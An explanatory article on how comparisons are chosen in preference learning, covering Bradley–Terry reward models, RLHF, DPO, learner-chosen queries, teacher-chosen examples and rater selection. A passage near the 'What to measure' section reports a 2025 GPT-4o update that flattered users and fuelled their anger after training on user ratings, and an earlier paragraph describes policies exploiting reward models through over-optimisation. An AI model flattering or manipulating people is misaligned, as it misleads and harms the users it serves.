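# Teacher-chosen versus learner-chosen examples in preference learning

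## Preference learning and who picks the comparisons

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system uses comparisons to learn what people want. A person looks at two options, such as two chatbot answers or two short videos of a robot at work, and labels the better one. The options and their label form a preference pair. The system uses many such pairs to learn a rule for telling better options from worse ones, and developers then train the chatbot or robot to do well by that rule. Labeling takes time and money, and the supply of possible pairs is practically endless, so someone has to choose which pairs to label. The learning system can pick pairs whose labels it can't predict confidently. A teacher who knows the goal can instead pick the pairs that explain it best, and a teacher who also follows the learner's progress can change the selection as the learner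 improves.

Comparisons can be easier for people to give than ideal answers or scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgements to train simulated robots and Atari players. They found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than scores and just as useful.

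### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a hidden score r and ties the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the chance that a person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

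A reward model is a learned function that supplies such scores. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, they compute the probability that the current scores give to the person's choice and use its negative logarithm as the error. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total error over all pairs. The formula predicts that people will almost always pick the higher-scoring option when the gap in scores is large, but people make mistakes on easy cases too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one label in ten is a coin flip, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

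Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train another model, called the policy. In the 2017 version, three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its simulated world and trained on the predicted reward, the system sent a human pairs of clips one or two seconds long to compare, and the reward model was refitted as labels accumulated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, applied the method to general text instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine model answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model was trained on those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

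In that last step, the policy maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble its training data. A policy trained too hard against the reward model moves away from such answers and gets high scores for bad ones, a failure that researchers call over-optimisation.

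Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from RLHF's own objective and used its exact solution: the best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

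r(answer) = β × log(policy's probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, leaving a formula about the policy alone. If β is 0.5 and the policy gives the preferred answer twice its reference probability and the rejected answer half its reference probability, the implied rewards differ by 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is two in three. Training raises that probability across the dataset. In the basic recipe, the reference policy generates the answers in each pair, but Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, in which case someone else has picked the pairs, quite possibly for a different model.

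### What one comparison rules out

Fitted scores hide what a single comparison contributes, so a toy example is clearer. In this example, a robot lays a table, and the reward for a layout is a weighted sum of how near the cup is to the plate and how much free space the diner has. Multiplying both weights by ten changes no ranking, so only the direction of the pair of weights matters. The possible directions form a circle, like the headings on a compass, with the weight on nearness increasing from west to east and the weight on space increasing from south to north.

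Before the person labels any pair, the weights could point in any direction on the circle. In the first pair, the two layouts have equal space and the person prefers the one with the nearer cup, so the weight on nearness is positive and the western half is ruled out. In the second pair, the cups are equally near and the person prefers the roomier layout, which rules out the southern half. The third pair offers a choice between a cup one step nearer and one step more space. The person chooses the nearer cup, so nearness outweighs space and only the 45 degrees between east and north-east remain.

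The reward functions not yet ruled out form the version space. The learner's belief gives each of them a weight for how plausible it is. A comparison that rules out half of the belief removes one bit. In general, a comparison that keeps a share s of the belief removes −log₂(s) bits, so keeping a quarter removes two. Bits are a convenient unit because they add across comparisons, while shares have to be multiplied. The three halvings that took 360 degrees down to 45 removed three bits, and going from 360 degrees to one would take about eight and a half.

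*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) applies this geometry to robots that learn from human teachers. In its two-weight illustration, the learner's own question removes half of the belief (one bit), while a pair from a teacher who knows the target removes three quarters (two bits). The learner cannot predict which side of the cut will survive, so it can expect at most one bit per question on average. Bits measure only how much of the belief a pair removes. Mirenzi and Admoni separately track whether the removed part was wrong, since a pair can keep the true direction and still remove good candidates close to it.

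Noise is one reason preference learning is harder in practice than in the compass example. The trained contractors who labeled comparisons for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of them. If a learner discards every reward function that contradicts a label, a single false label can permanently remove the true one. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) found earlier methods of this kind highly vulnerable to false labels. A learner can reduce this risk by giving each reward function a weight instead of discarding any. Under the Bradley–Terry numbers above, a label for A multiplies the weight by 0.73 for a reward function that scores A one point higher than B, and by 0.27 for one that scores B one point higher. The second function loses weight relative to the first, but later labels can restore it.

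The other difficulty is the number of weights. The compass has two, but Liu and colleagues report that a reward model built on the language model LLaMA 7B works with a representation of 4,096 dimensions. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that, when labels are noiseless and rewards are weighted sums, the number of bits needed to get close to the true reward grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, whoever picks the pairs. Nobody can write out a full belief about that many weights, so developers approximate it. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and used the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty.

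### Choosing and labelling are separate jobs

Random selection draws comparisons by chance from the available pool and is the baseline for the other methods. For the table-laying robot, it could draw any two layouts. A learner-chosen query is a comparison that the learning system picks and someone else labels, an approach called active learning. The robot would pick two layouts where about half of the remaining candidate reward functions score one higher and about half score the other higher.

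In machine teaching, the teacher chooses each example and supplies its label, because the teacher knows the right answer or thinks they do. The theory studies how small a teaching set can be, meaning a set of labelled examples that rules out every hypothesis except the target. A human teacher might build two layouts that differ only in the position of the cup. An adaptive teacher also looks at the learner's current state, and moves on to the fork once the robot has learned where the cup goes.

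A teacher tends to both choose and label the examples, whereas a learner's query leaves the labelling to someone else. When a teacher's set works well, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the pairs were informative or the labels were unusually good. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. For each prompt, a pool of 30 language models writes candidate answers. A reward model estimates each answer's score and how uncertain that estimate is, a selection rule picks two answers, a large language model judge labels the pair, and the reward model retrains on the result. Only the selection rule changes between experiments, so random selection and the learner's choices are compared using the same prompts and the same judge.

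One of the rules in that comparison uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a very small model with one from a much larger model in the same family and labels the larger model's answer as preferred. This is a teacher-chosen example in which the teacher is replaced by a rule of thumb that larger models give better answers, so the labels are only as reliable as that rule.

### Who chooses what in a working pipeline

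Choosing examples in RLHF means choosing the prompt, the candidate answers, which of those answers to compare, who labels them, and the order in which the learner receives the pairs. Different parties usually make these choices, so most real systems combine teacher and learner choices.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected over a million comparisons to train its chatbot. A rater wrote a prompt, two variants of the model each answered it, and the rater marked which answer was better and by how much. Raters acted like teachers when they wrote the prompts, and the safety guidelines included instructions to try adversarial ones. But raters could not choose the two answers. If both were bad in the same way, no label could show what a good answer looks like.

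*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to teacher-chosen examples. Seven scholars of Islamic ethics, law and theology spent about a year writing prompts meant to expose failures. Three models answered each prompt, and the scholars kept a prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable. They then wrote better answers or revised existing ones, and a simple rule paired accepted answers with rejected ones. In 91% of the 5,386 pairs, the preferred answer is an expert's. The rejected answers still come from models, including the one to be trained, so the learner's current behaviour partly determines what the data can contain.

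In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), raters in five countries judged answers to some prompts the researchers had fixed in advance and to others the raters wrote themselves.

| Pipeline | Prompt | Candidate answers | Pair | Label | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | none; the policy acts in a simulation | clips of the policy's behaviour | the learner, by disagreement among its reward models | contractors | as training runs |
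| *Llama 2* | raters | two variants of the model | the same two answers | the rater who wrote the prompt | weekly batches |
| Zhang and colleagues | researchers and raters | one model, with instructions to vary its answers | best of four against the rest | raters in five countries | conversations of two to four turns |
| Sencar and colleagues | experts | three models, plus the experts' own answers | a fixed rule: accepted against rejected | experts | one finished dataset |

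The candidate answers may be the most underrated of these choices. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found wide differences in the values they wanted answers to reflect, while answers from 21 language models leaned almost uniformly towards secular and self-expressive values. When a model produced four answers to an everyday prompt with no special instruction, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. If an answer is missing, people who would have preferred it cannot choose it, however many labels the developer buys.

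When the pairs already exist, someone must still choose which to use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) drew on public collections and prioritized pairs similar to those on which its reward model made mistakes or had low confidence. The learner's own outputs are enough to detect low confidence, but identifying mistakes requires a trusted label, so this rule combines information from the learner and a teacher.

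Raters also differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the gap in scores by a reliability number for each rater. With a gap of one point, a rater with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time, so the same pair gives more information when the first rater judges it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a simpler method, collecting ratings from three to five raters on every pair and averaging the three that agreed most.

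Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches because the policy kept changing, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a new policy's answers. It kept the data on-policy, meaning that the answers were sampled from the current version of the policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta was also making prompts harder after each round, targeting areas where the model lagged. Meta was therefore an adaptive teacher, though a slow one, since it adjusted after each round rather than after each example.

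Little is known about how the leading laboratories divide these choices today. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' own documents, found that Anthropic's crowd workers typed their own prompts in 2022, but found nothing on the question in the company's later publications. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still reported using crowd workers for "preference selection" but did not say who picks what they see.

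### What to measure

Three measures make the ways of choosing comparable: the labels needed, the coverage of rare cases, and the room for exploitation.

The number of labelled pairs is a poor guide to the work behind them. A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs, which overlap so heavily that OpenAI's reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent. By contrast, one selection rule that Melikidze and colleagues tested has the judge assess all 30 candidate answers to obtain a single pair. Writing the preferred answer from scratch also takes an expert far more effort than clicking on it.

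Random sampling can miss rare cases almost entirely. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous in a particular way, a random draw of 33,000 prompts, the size of the InstructGPT comparison set, will contain about three such requests. Experts looking for failures can find many more, but the resulting dataset no longer resembles ordinary use, as Sencar and colleagues openly accept for theirs.

Room for exploitation is how far a method of choosing examples lets one side skew the result, whether or not anyone intends it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users wrote the prompts and judged the model's answers, a familiar division of labour, though they rated single answers rather than comparing them. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's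 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) named the ratings as a likely contributor, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the update's several changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

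## How a learner picks its own questions

A learner that picks its own comparisons has to rank them before anyone has answered them, using a formula called an acquisition rule. In the standard loop, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the rule scores every unlabelled item in a pool, people label the highest-scoring items, and the model retrains. With comparisons the pool is large, since 1,000 robot clips make 499,500 possible pairs.

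Ideally, a pair's score would be the improvement its label brings after retraining. Computing that requires the true probability of each answer, which is unknown, and a retrained model for every pair and every possible answer, which is infeasible for a neural network. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that finding the best series of questions is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known. The robot in that paper, like most learners of this kind, picks one question at a time using a score that is easier to compute.

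### Disagreement and volume removal

Ensemble disagreement, which Christiano and colleagues used, is probably the simplest score. Several reward models each predict the winner of every candidate pair, and the learner picks the pair on which they are most evenly split. With five models, a three-to-two split ranks above four-to-one, and a pair on which all five agree comes last. The main drawback is having to train several models. Melikidze and colleagues reduce the training needed by freezing a pretrained language model and training only small scoring heads on top of it. They use the average of the heads' scores as the reward estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

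In volume removal, the learner picks the pair whose answer should rule out the most reward functions, without knowing which answer it will get. If 90% of its belief about the reward function predicts A, the answer B would remove 90% of the belief, but the likelier answer A would remove only 10%. With noiseless labels, the best choice is therefore a pair that splits the belief evenly, because either answer removes half.

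When raters make mistakes, no answer rules anything out completely, and the rule counts the weight that the reward functions should lose on average. That comes to

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) is the probability of answer A, averaged over the belief. The score peaks at 0.5, when the learner gives both answers equal odds.

### Why one answer is worth at most one bit

Mirenzi and Admoni derive a ceiling that applies to any rule of this kind. Suppose a share m of the belief predicts that the person will pick A, and suppose the belief is a fair summary of what the learner knows. Then the answer is A with probability m, and it removes −log₂(m) bits. The answer is B with probability 1 − m, and it removes −log₂(1 − m) bits. The expected gain is the average of the two:

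H(m) = −m log₂(m) − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

When m = 0.5, the two answers are equally likely and each removes one bit of uncertainty, so the expected gain is one bit, the maximum for any m. When m = 0.9, the likely answer removes 0.15 bits and the unlikely one removes 3.32 bits. The unlikely answer comes up one time in ten, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits.

The derivation assumes only that the learner chooses the pair without knowing the target, so a better rule for choosing questions can't beat the limit. A teacher who knows the target can beat it by choosing a pair whose true answer is the one the learner thinks unlikely. In the table-laying example, narrowing the compass from 360 degrees to one takes about eight and a half bits, so the learner needs at least eight or nine questions on average. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, a learner choosing its own questions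 needed about 1.6 per weight (16 for ten weights and 48 for thirty) to reach an alignment of 0.8 with the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match.

Noise reduces the most a learner can gain from one answer. If a rater picks the wrong option 20% of the time, whatever the pair, even a learner that knew the reward function exactly would have H(0.2), or 0.72 bits, of uncertainty about the answer. That uncertainty isn't about the reward, so subtracting it from the total leaves at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits per answer. The compass example now takes about 31 questions. The lopsided pair loses proportionally more, falling from 0.47 bits to about 0.10.

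Real raters are roughly in this range. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, the rate expected if each erred independently on 16% of pairs. At that error rate, an answer gives at most 0.37 bits of information. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of their disagreement was presumably a difference of taste rather than error.

### Questions that people can answer

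Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with even splits using the example of a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate. It assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second divides this range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible volume-removal score, 0.5. The person has to guess, so each answer has a probability of one half, but the robot learns nothing from the answer. In their view, volume removal worked in earlier studies only because the search for the best pair tended to stop at one that scored lower but was more useful.

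The underlying fault is that the score can't separate two reasons for being unsure of an answer. The learner may not know what the person wants, which a label can fix, or the person may have no clear preference between the options, which a label can't fix. Information gain separates them by subtraction:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward function were known

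To compute it, the learner draws a sample of reward functions from its belief and calculates the probability of answer A under each one. It then takes H of the average probability and subtracts the average of the individual H values. Houlsby and colleagues proposed the same calculation in 2011 and called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

Suppose the table-laying robot has ten equally plausible reward functions left and is choosing which of three pairs to ask about. Here, disagreement about a pair is the variance of the predicted winner across the ten functions.

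| Pair | Predicted chance that the person picks A | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical layouts | 51% from five functions, 49% from five | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 bits |
| A nearer cup against more space | 95% from five functions, 5% from five | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| A tidy layout against a cluttered one | 95% from nine functions, 5% from one | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 bits |

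Disagreement and volume removal both rate the nearly identical layouts as highly as the real dispute between cup and space. Information gain ranks those layouts last, below a pair whose answer the robot can mostly guess. An ensemble can partly avoid overrating them by measuring the spread of its predicted probabilities instead of its predicted winners, because 51% and 49% are close together even though they predict different winners.

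Bıyık and colleagues compared two rules for choosing questions, volume removal and information gain, on simulated users and on people. With 100 random reward functions, learning was faster with information gain in all four simulated tasks. This held even when users could answer "about equal", an option that helped volume removal considerably. They then tested 15 people on a driving task and a throwing task on a screen, and 12 on a task with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions.

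These studies are small, and their participants saw no randomly selected pairs. Simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones, so much of what made information-gain questions easier was avoiding the bad questions that volume removal selects.

The theoretical support for the rule has also weakened. The 2019 paper claimed that picking the most informative question each time produces a series of questions close to the best possible one. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021), a longer journal article, no longer makes this claim. The proof works only if further questions add less and less value, even when each question depends on earlier answers, and information gain lacks that property.

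The rule does provide a way to decide when to stop. If developers assign each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, the robot can stop once the best remaining question is worth less than its penalty. The 2021 article also shows how much the starting belief matters. When simulated users first gave one demonstration of the task, ten questions achieved as much as 30 without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

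To choose questions by information gain, a learner must sample from its belief about the model's parameters, which is easy with a handful of weights and hard with a neural network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a belief over only 200 directions in which the network's parameters can move. This ran about five times as fast as training an ensemble of five networks. They also tested several rules for choosing questions, combining them with five ways of estimating uncertainty, on 12 simulated control tasks with up to 60 questions each. Only information gain matched or beat random selection with all five ways of estimating uncertainty. So a learner that chooses questions by disagreement can do worse than random selection if it estimates its uncertainty poorly.

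The labels in those tests came from a formula. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers instead, none of the methods fitted the labels well, and Zhou and Biyik attributed this to the workers wanting different things. Information gain also relies on the developer's model of human error. If that model overestimates how accurately people choose, near-ties look informative again.

### Designing questions for all the weights at once

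Statisticians' long-established theory for choosing measurements applies to preference learning because, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, the Bradley–Terry model becomes logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The input is the difference between the two options' features, and the output is the probability that the person picks one of them.

In this setting, each label adds to an information matrix, a square table that records how precisely the labels so far determine each weight and each combination of weights. A D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximise the determinant of this matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose the table-laying robot has ten questions, and each can test either the cup or the space. Up to a constant, five of each gives a determinant of 5 × 5 = 25, while nine and one gives 9 × 1 =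 9. A D-optimal design therefore spreads the questions over everything the robot has to learn. A G-optimal design instead minimises the largest uncertainty about any single pair in the pool.

How much a label contributes depends on the feature difference between the two options and on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks A. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criticise earlier designs for leaving it out and so counting a nearly certain choice as much as an uncertain one. A label on two identical options contributes nothing, because their feature difference is zero.

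### Spending labels on close calls

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical designs have the wrong goal. Their learner must identify the preferred option in each of a fixed pool of pairs. For that purpose, the width of the uncertainty range around a pair's score gap matters less than whether the range includes zero. Suppose the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, for one pair, and 0.1, give or take 0.5, for another. A G-optimal design would select the first pair because its range is wider, even though the whole range, from 1 to 5, is positive and the winner is already clear. The second pair's winner is still uncertain because its range includes zero.

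The objective divides the width of the uncertainty about each pair by the true size of the pair's gap. The learner spreads its labels across pairs to minimize the largest of these ratios. It doesn't know the true gaps, so it works in rounds. The algorithm starts with a G-optimal warm-up, then estimates the gaps, drops the pairs whose winner is clear, and plans the next round around the rest.

Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the final model orders every pair in the pool correctly. The number of labels needed depends on how hard the pool is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. In a pool of d pairs that each test a separate weight, where every gap is 1 except one small gap ε, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels. A simpler greedy version of their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels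 versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the language model that supplies the features can't change during training.
- No pair in the pool is an exact tie.
- The developer knows in advance roughly how lopsided the most lopsided pair is.
- At the end, people label all the pairs from the main rounds again, and the final model uses only the new answers. The error bound fails if earlier answers influenced the choice of pairs.

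Relabelling doubles the number of labels needed in the main rounds. The proof requires independent answers, and relabelling provides them only if raters don't simply repeat their earlier answers.

Zhao and Jun also compare the main term of their label count with a theoretical minimum. The two are close when raters are fairly evenly split on every pair, but the comparison becomes looser as raters favor one option more strongly. The multiplier relating the two is about 0.6 if raters pick the better option at most 73% of the time, and about 19 if they pick it up to 99.3% of the time.

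For their main experiment, Zhao and Jun used the greedy version, which always asks about the pair with the largest uncertainty width minus estimated gap. For the two pairs above, the values are 2 − 3 = −1 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it asks about the second pair. The learner revealed labels in batches of 50 from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. A frozen Gemma 2 model supplied the features. Over 50 runs, the learner predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design stalled after a good start, while uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs closest to 50:50, was slow at first but caught up.

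The resulting reward models also picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models both rated the greedy method's picks above those of every alternative, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Zhao and Jun used only artificial data to test the algorithm that has the guarantee, and they tested a simplified version that fits the model to all the labels collected so far. This version confirmed more winners than the alternatives did. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it kept selecting hard pairs that all tested the same thing.

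This overlaps with the approach of Bıyık and colleagues, who want the robot to avoid near-ties. Both would have the robot ask whether the person prefers a nearer cup or more space, because the options differ a lot and the learner can't tell which the person would choose, and neither would have it ask about two identical layouts. They differ on pairs that the person finds almost equal. Zhao and Jun's learner keeps requesting labels on such a pair until it knows the winner, and the number it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the options. A learner that uses information gain asks about something else.

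When two answers are almost equally good, moving on to another question seems the better policy for training a chatbot, since confusing them does little harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how much their kind of accuracy improves the final language model. Their main experiment also can't show how well people judge such close pairs, because it used existing labels instead of asking people the questions the learner picked.

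### Thompson sampling

All the rules so far are designed to learn the reward function as well as possible. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments, is designed to find good options while the learner is still learning. For comparisons, it is mainly used in the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to settle on the best. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine.

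In a simple version, the learner draws a reward function at random from its belief, so likelier functions come up more often, and picks the option that scores highest under it. It then draws another function to pick a second option to compare with the first, redrawing if it gets the same option. Each option is the best one under a plausible reward function, and the randomness of the draws makes the learner explore.

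If the robot gives three layouts a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being the best, about 71% of its questions will compare the two most likely layouts and about 8% will compare the two least likely. This saves labels if the aim is to find a single good layout, but it leaves the order of the weaker ones uncertain. Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model only by its top choice because a model can find the best of three answers and still misorder the other two. A policy in training produces many answers that are not the best, and the reward model has to rank those too.

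### Choosing whom to ask

A learner can also choose the rater. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues draw the pairs at random, and the learner chooses only who judges them. Each rater has a known rationality, another name for the reliability number that multiplies the gap in scores.

A learner often learns more from a rater who makes some mistakes than from the most rational one. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better of two restaurants, however small the difference, so the answers never reveal its size. Someone with a rationality of 1 picks the better restaurant 62% of the time if the gap is half a point and 88% of the time if it is two points, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. This works only because mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. If a rater errs on 20% of all pairs regardless of the gap, the mistakes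 reveal nothing about its size.

*Dual Active Learning* gives a formula that shows when a less rational rater is the better choice. The information in one label is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where β is the rater's rationality and p is the probability that the rater picks the better option in a given pair. If the two options differ in reward by one point, a rater with a β of 2 is much more useful than one with a β of 0.5, with values of 0.42 and 0.06. If they differ by four points, the more rational rater is right 99.97% of the time, and the value of that rater's label drops to 0.0013. The less rational rater is right 88% of the time, and the value is 0.026, about twenty times as much. By this formula, the ideal rater for any pair picks the better option about 92% of the time.

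The formula assumes that the learner already has a fair estimate of the gap. Early on, the learner doesn't know which option is better, and asking a reliable rater is the fastest way to find out. Barnett and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated restaurant recommender with three weights and 21 raters, whose rationality ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the most useful rationality level started high and fell as the learner's belief narrowed. Choosing the rater by expected improvement worked better than always asking the most rational rater or choosing one at random.

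*Dual Active Learning* chooses both the conversation to be labelled and the rater who labels it. Liu and colleagues let each rater's rationality vary by subject, so that someone can be reliable on music but erratic on economics. At each step, the learner calculates how much each combination of conversation and rater would raise the determinant of the information matrix. It sends the conversation to the rater in the combination that would raise it most, updates its estimate and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, this makes the region of plausible weights as small as any selection method can. Choosing only the conversations or only the raters generally leaves a larger region.

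The proof assumes that the raters' rationality is known. In practice, developers would first have to collect extra labels to estimate it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that legal questions should not go only to lawyers and judges. This follows if laypeople share lawyers' preferences and their mistakes are random. But laypeople may consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. The model would then learn this error as a real preference, and asking such raters more often would reinforce it.

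## How few examples a teacher needs

The one-bit limit on a learner's questions doesn't apply to a teacher who knows the answer, and learning theorists have calculated how much difference this makes. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, supplied the standard way to count. They start from a class of possible targets, such as all the orders in which a person might rank eight meals, and a pool of examples that the teacher labels truthfully. Ruling out all the other targets in the class takes a larger teaching set for some targets than for others, and the teaching dimension goes by the most demanding one:

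teaching dimension of a class = the largest value, over all its targets, of the size of the target's smallest teaching set

Any learner that chooses a target that fits the examples ends up with the right one, so the teacher doesn't need to know how the learner works or which targets it considers first.

An optimal teacher never needs more examples than a learner that asks questions until it is certain. Once the learner is certain, its answered questions rule out every alternative to the target, so they form a teaching set, and the smallest teaching set can't be larger.

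### Ranking eight meals

Suppose a person ranks eight meals from A, the best, to H, the worst, and never mislabels a pair. There are 28 possible pairs. A teacher who knows the ranking needs only the seven adjacent ones: A over B, B over C, and so on to G over H. The other 21 follow, since a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The teacher can't drop any of the seven. If D and E traded places, the new ranking would agree with the true one on all 27 other pairs, so only a label on D and E distinguishes the two rankings. The same argument applies to every ranking, so the teaching dimension is exactly seven.

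A learner that doesn't know the ranking must narrow down 8! = 40,320 possibilities. Each answer at best halves them, and 15 halvings can separate only 32,768 rankings, so the learner needs at least 16 questions in the worst case. A sorting method from 1959 never needs more than 16. The 16 answers must include the same seven adjacent pairs, and the learner needs the other nine because it doesn't know in advance which pairs are adjacent.

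Random selection needs many more examples. If someone shuffles the 28 pairs and labels them one by one, the learner is certain only once the last of the seven adjacent pairs has been labeled. This takes 7 × 29/8, or about 25, labels on average.

### How far a learner can fall behind

The ranking learner needs a little over twice as many examples as the teacher. The gap is wider in other problems. Suppose a travel assistant is learning how long a train journey can get before a person would rather fly, and the pool has 1,023 journey times. A teacher needs at most two examples: the longest journey on which the person takes the train and the shortest on which they fly. A learner has to find the limit by repeatedly halving its 1,024 possible positions, which takes ten questions.

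Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, bounded this gap with a quantity called the extended teaching dimension. For every way of labelling the whole pool, including labellings that no target in the class would produce, one finds the smallest number of its labels that leaves at most one target possible. The extended teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers. For the travel assistant it is two, because an impossible labelling has the person flying on some journey and taking the train on a longer one, and those two labels together contradict every target.

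In its simplest form, the bound comes from a voting strategy. The learner lets all the remaining targets vote on the label of every example, which produces a majority labelling. It then asks about the few examples whose majority labels would leave at most one target. If every answer agrees with the majority, the search is over. If one answer goes against the majority, at least half of the remaining targets drop out, and the learner holds a new vote. With N targets there can be at most log₂(N) such rounds, so

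questions needed ≤ extended teaching dimension × log₂(N)

For the travel assistant, the bound is 2 × 10 = 20 questions, twice as many as it needs. For the eight meals, the extended teaching dimension is seven, so the bound is 7 × 15.3, or about 107 questions, which is no use because there are only 28 pairs to ask about. The bound is helpful when the extended teaching dimension is small, as with the travel assistant, but is of little use for unrestricted rankings.

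### Three bits from one label

Seven yes-or-no answers can form only 2⁷ = 128 different patterns, yet the teacher's seven examples single out one ranking from 40,320, which takes 15.3 bits. The extra bits come from the labels after the first, each of which removes more than one bit. "A over B" rules out half of the rankings, so it removes one bit. Meal C could then be above both, between them or below both, all equally likely, and "B over C" leaves only the last of these, which removes 1.6 bits. By the last example, the learner knows the order of the first seven meals, and H could be in any of eight places. "G over H" leaves only the bottom one, which removes three bits.

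A good learner wouldn't ask about G and H at this point, because the expected gain is only 0.54 bits. Seven times in eight, the answer would be "H over G", which removes only 0.19 bits of uncertainty.

The figure of 128 patterns applies to seven questions fixed in advance. But the teacher also picks the pairs, and there are almost 1.2 million ways to pick seven pairs out of 28.

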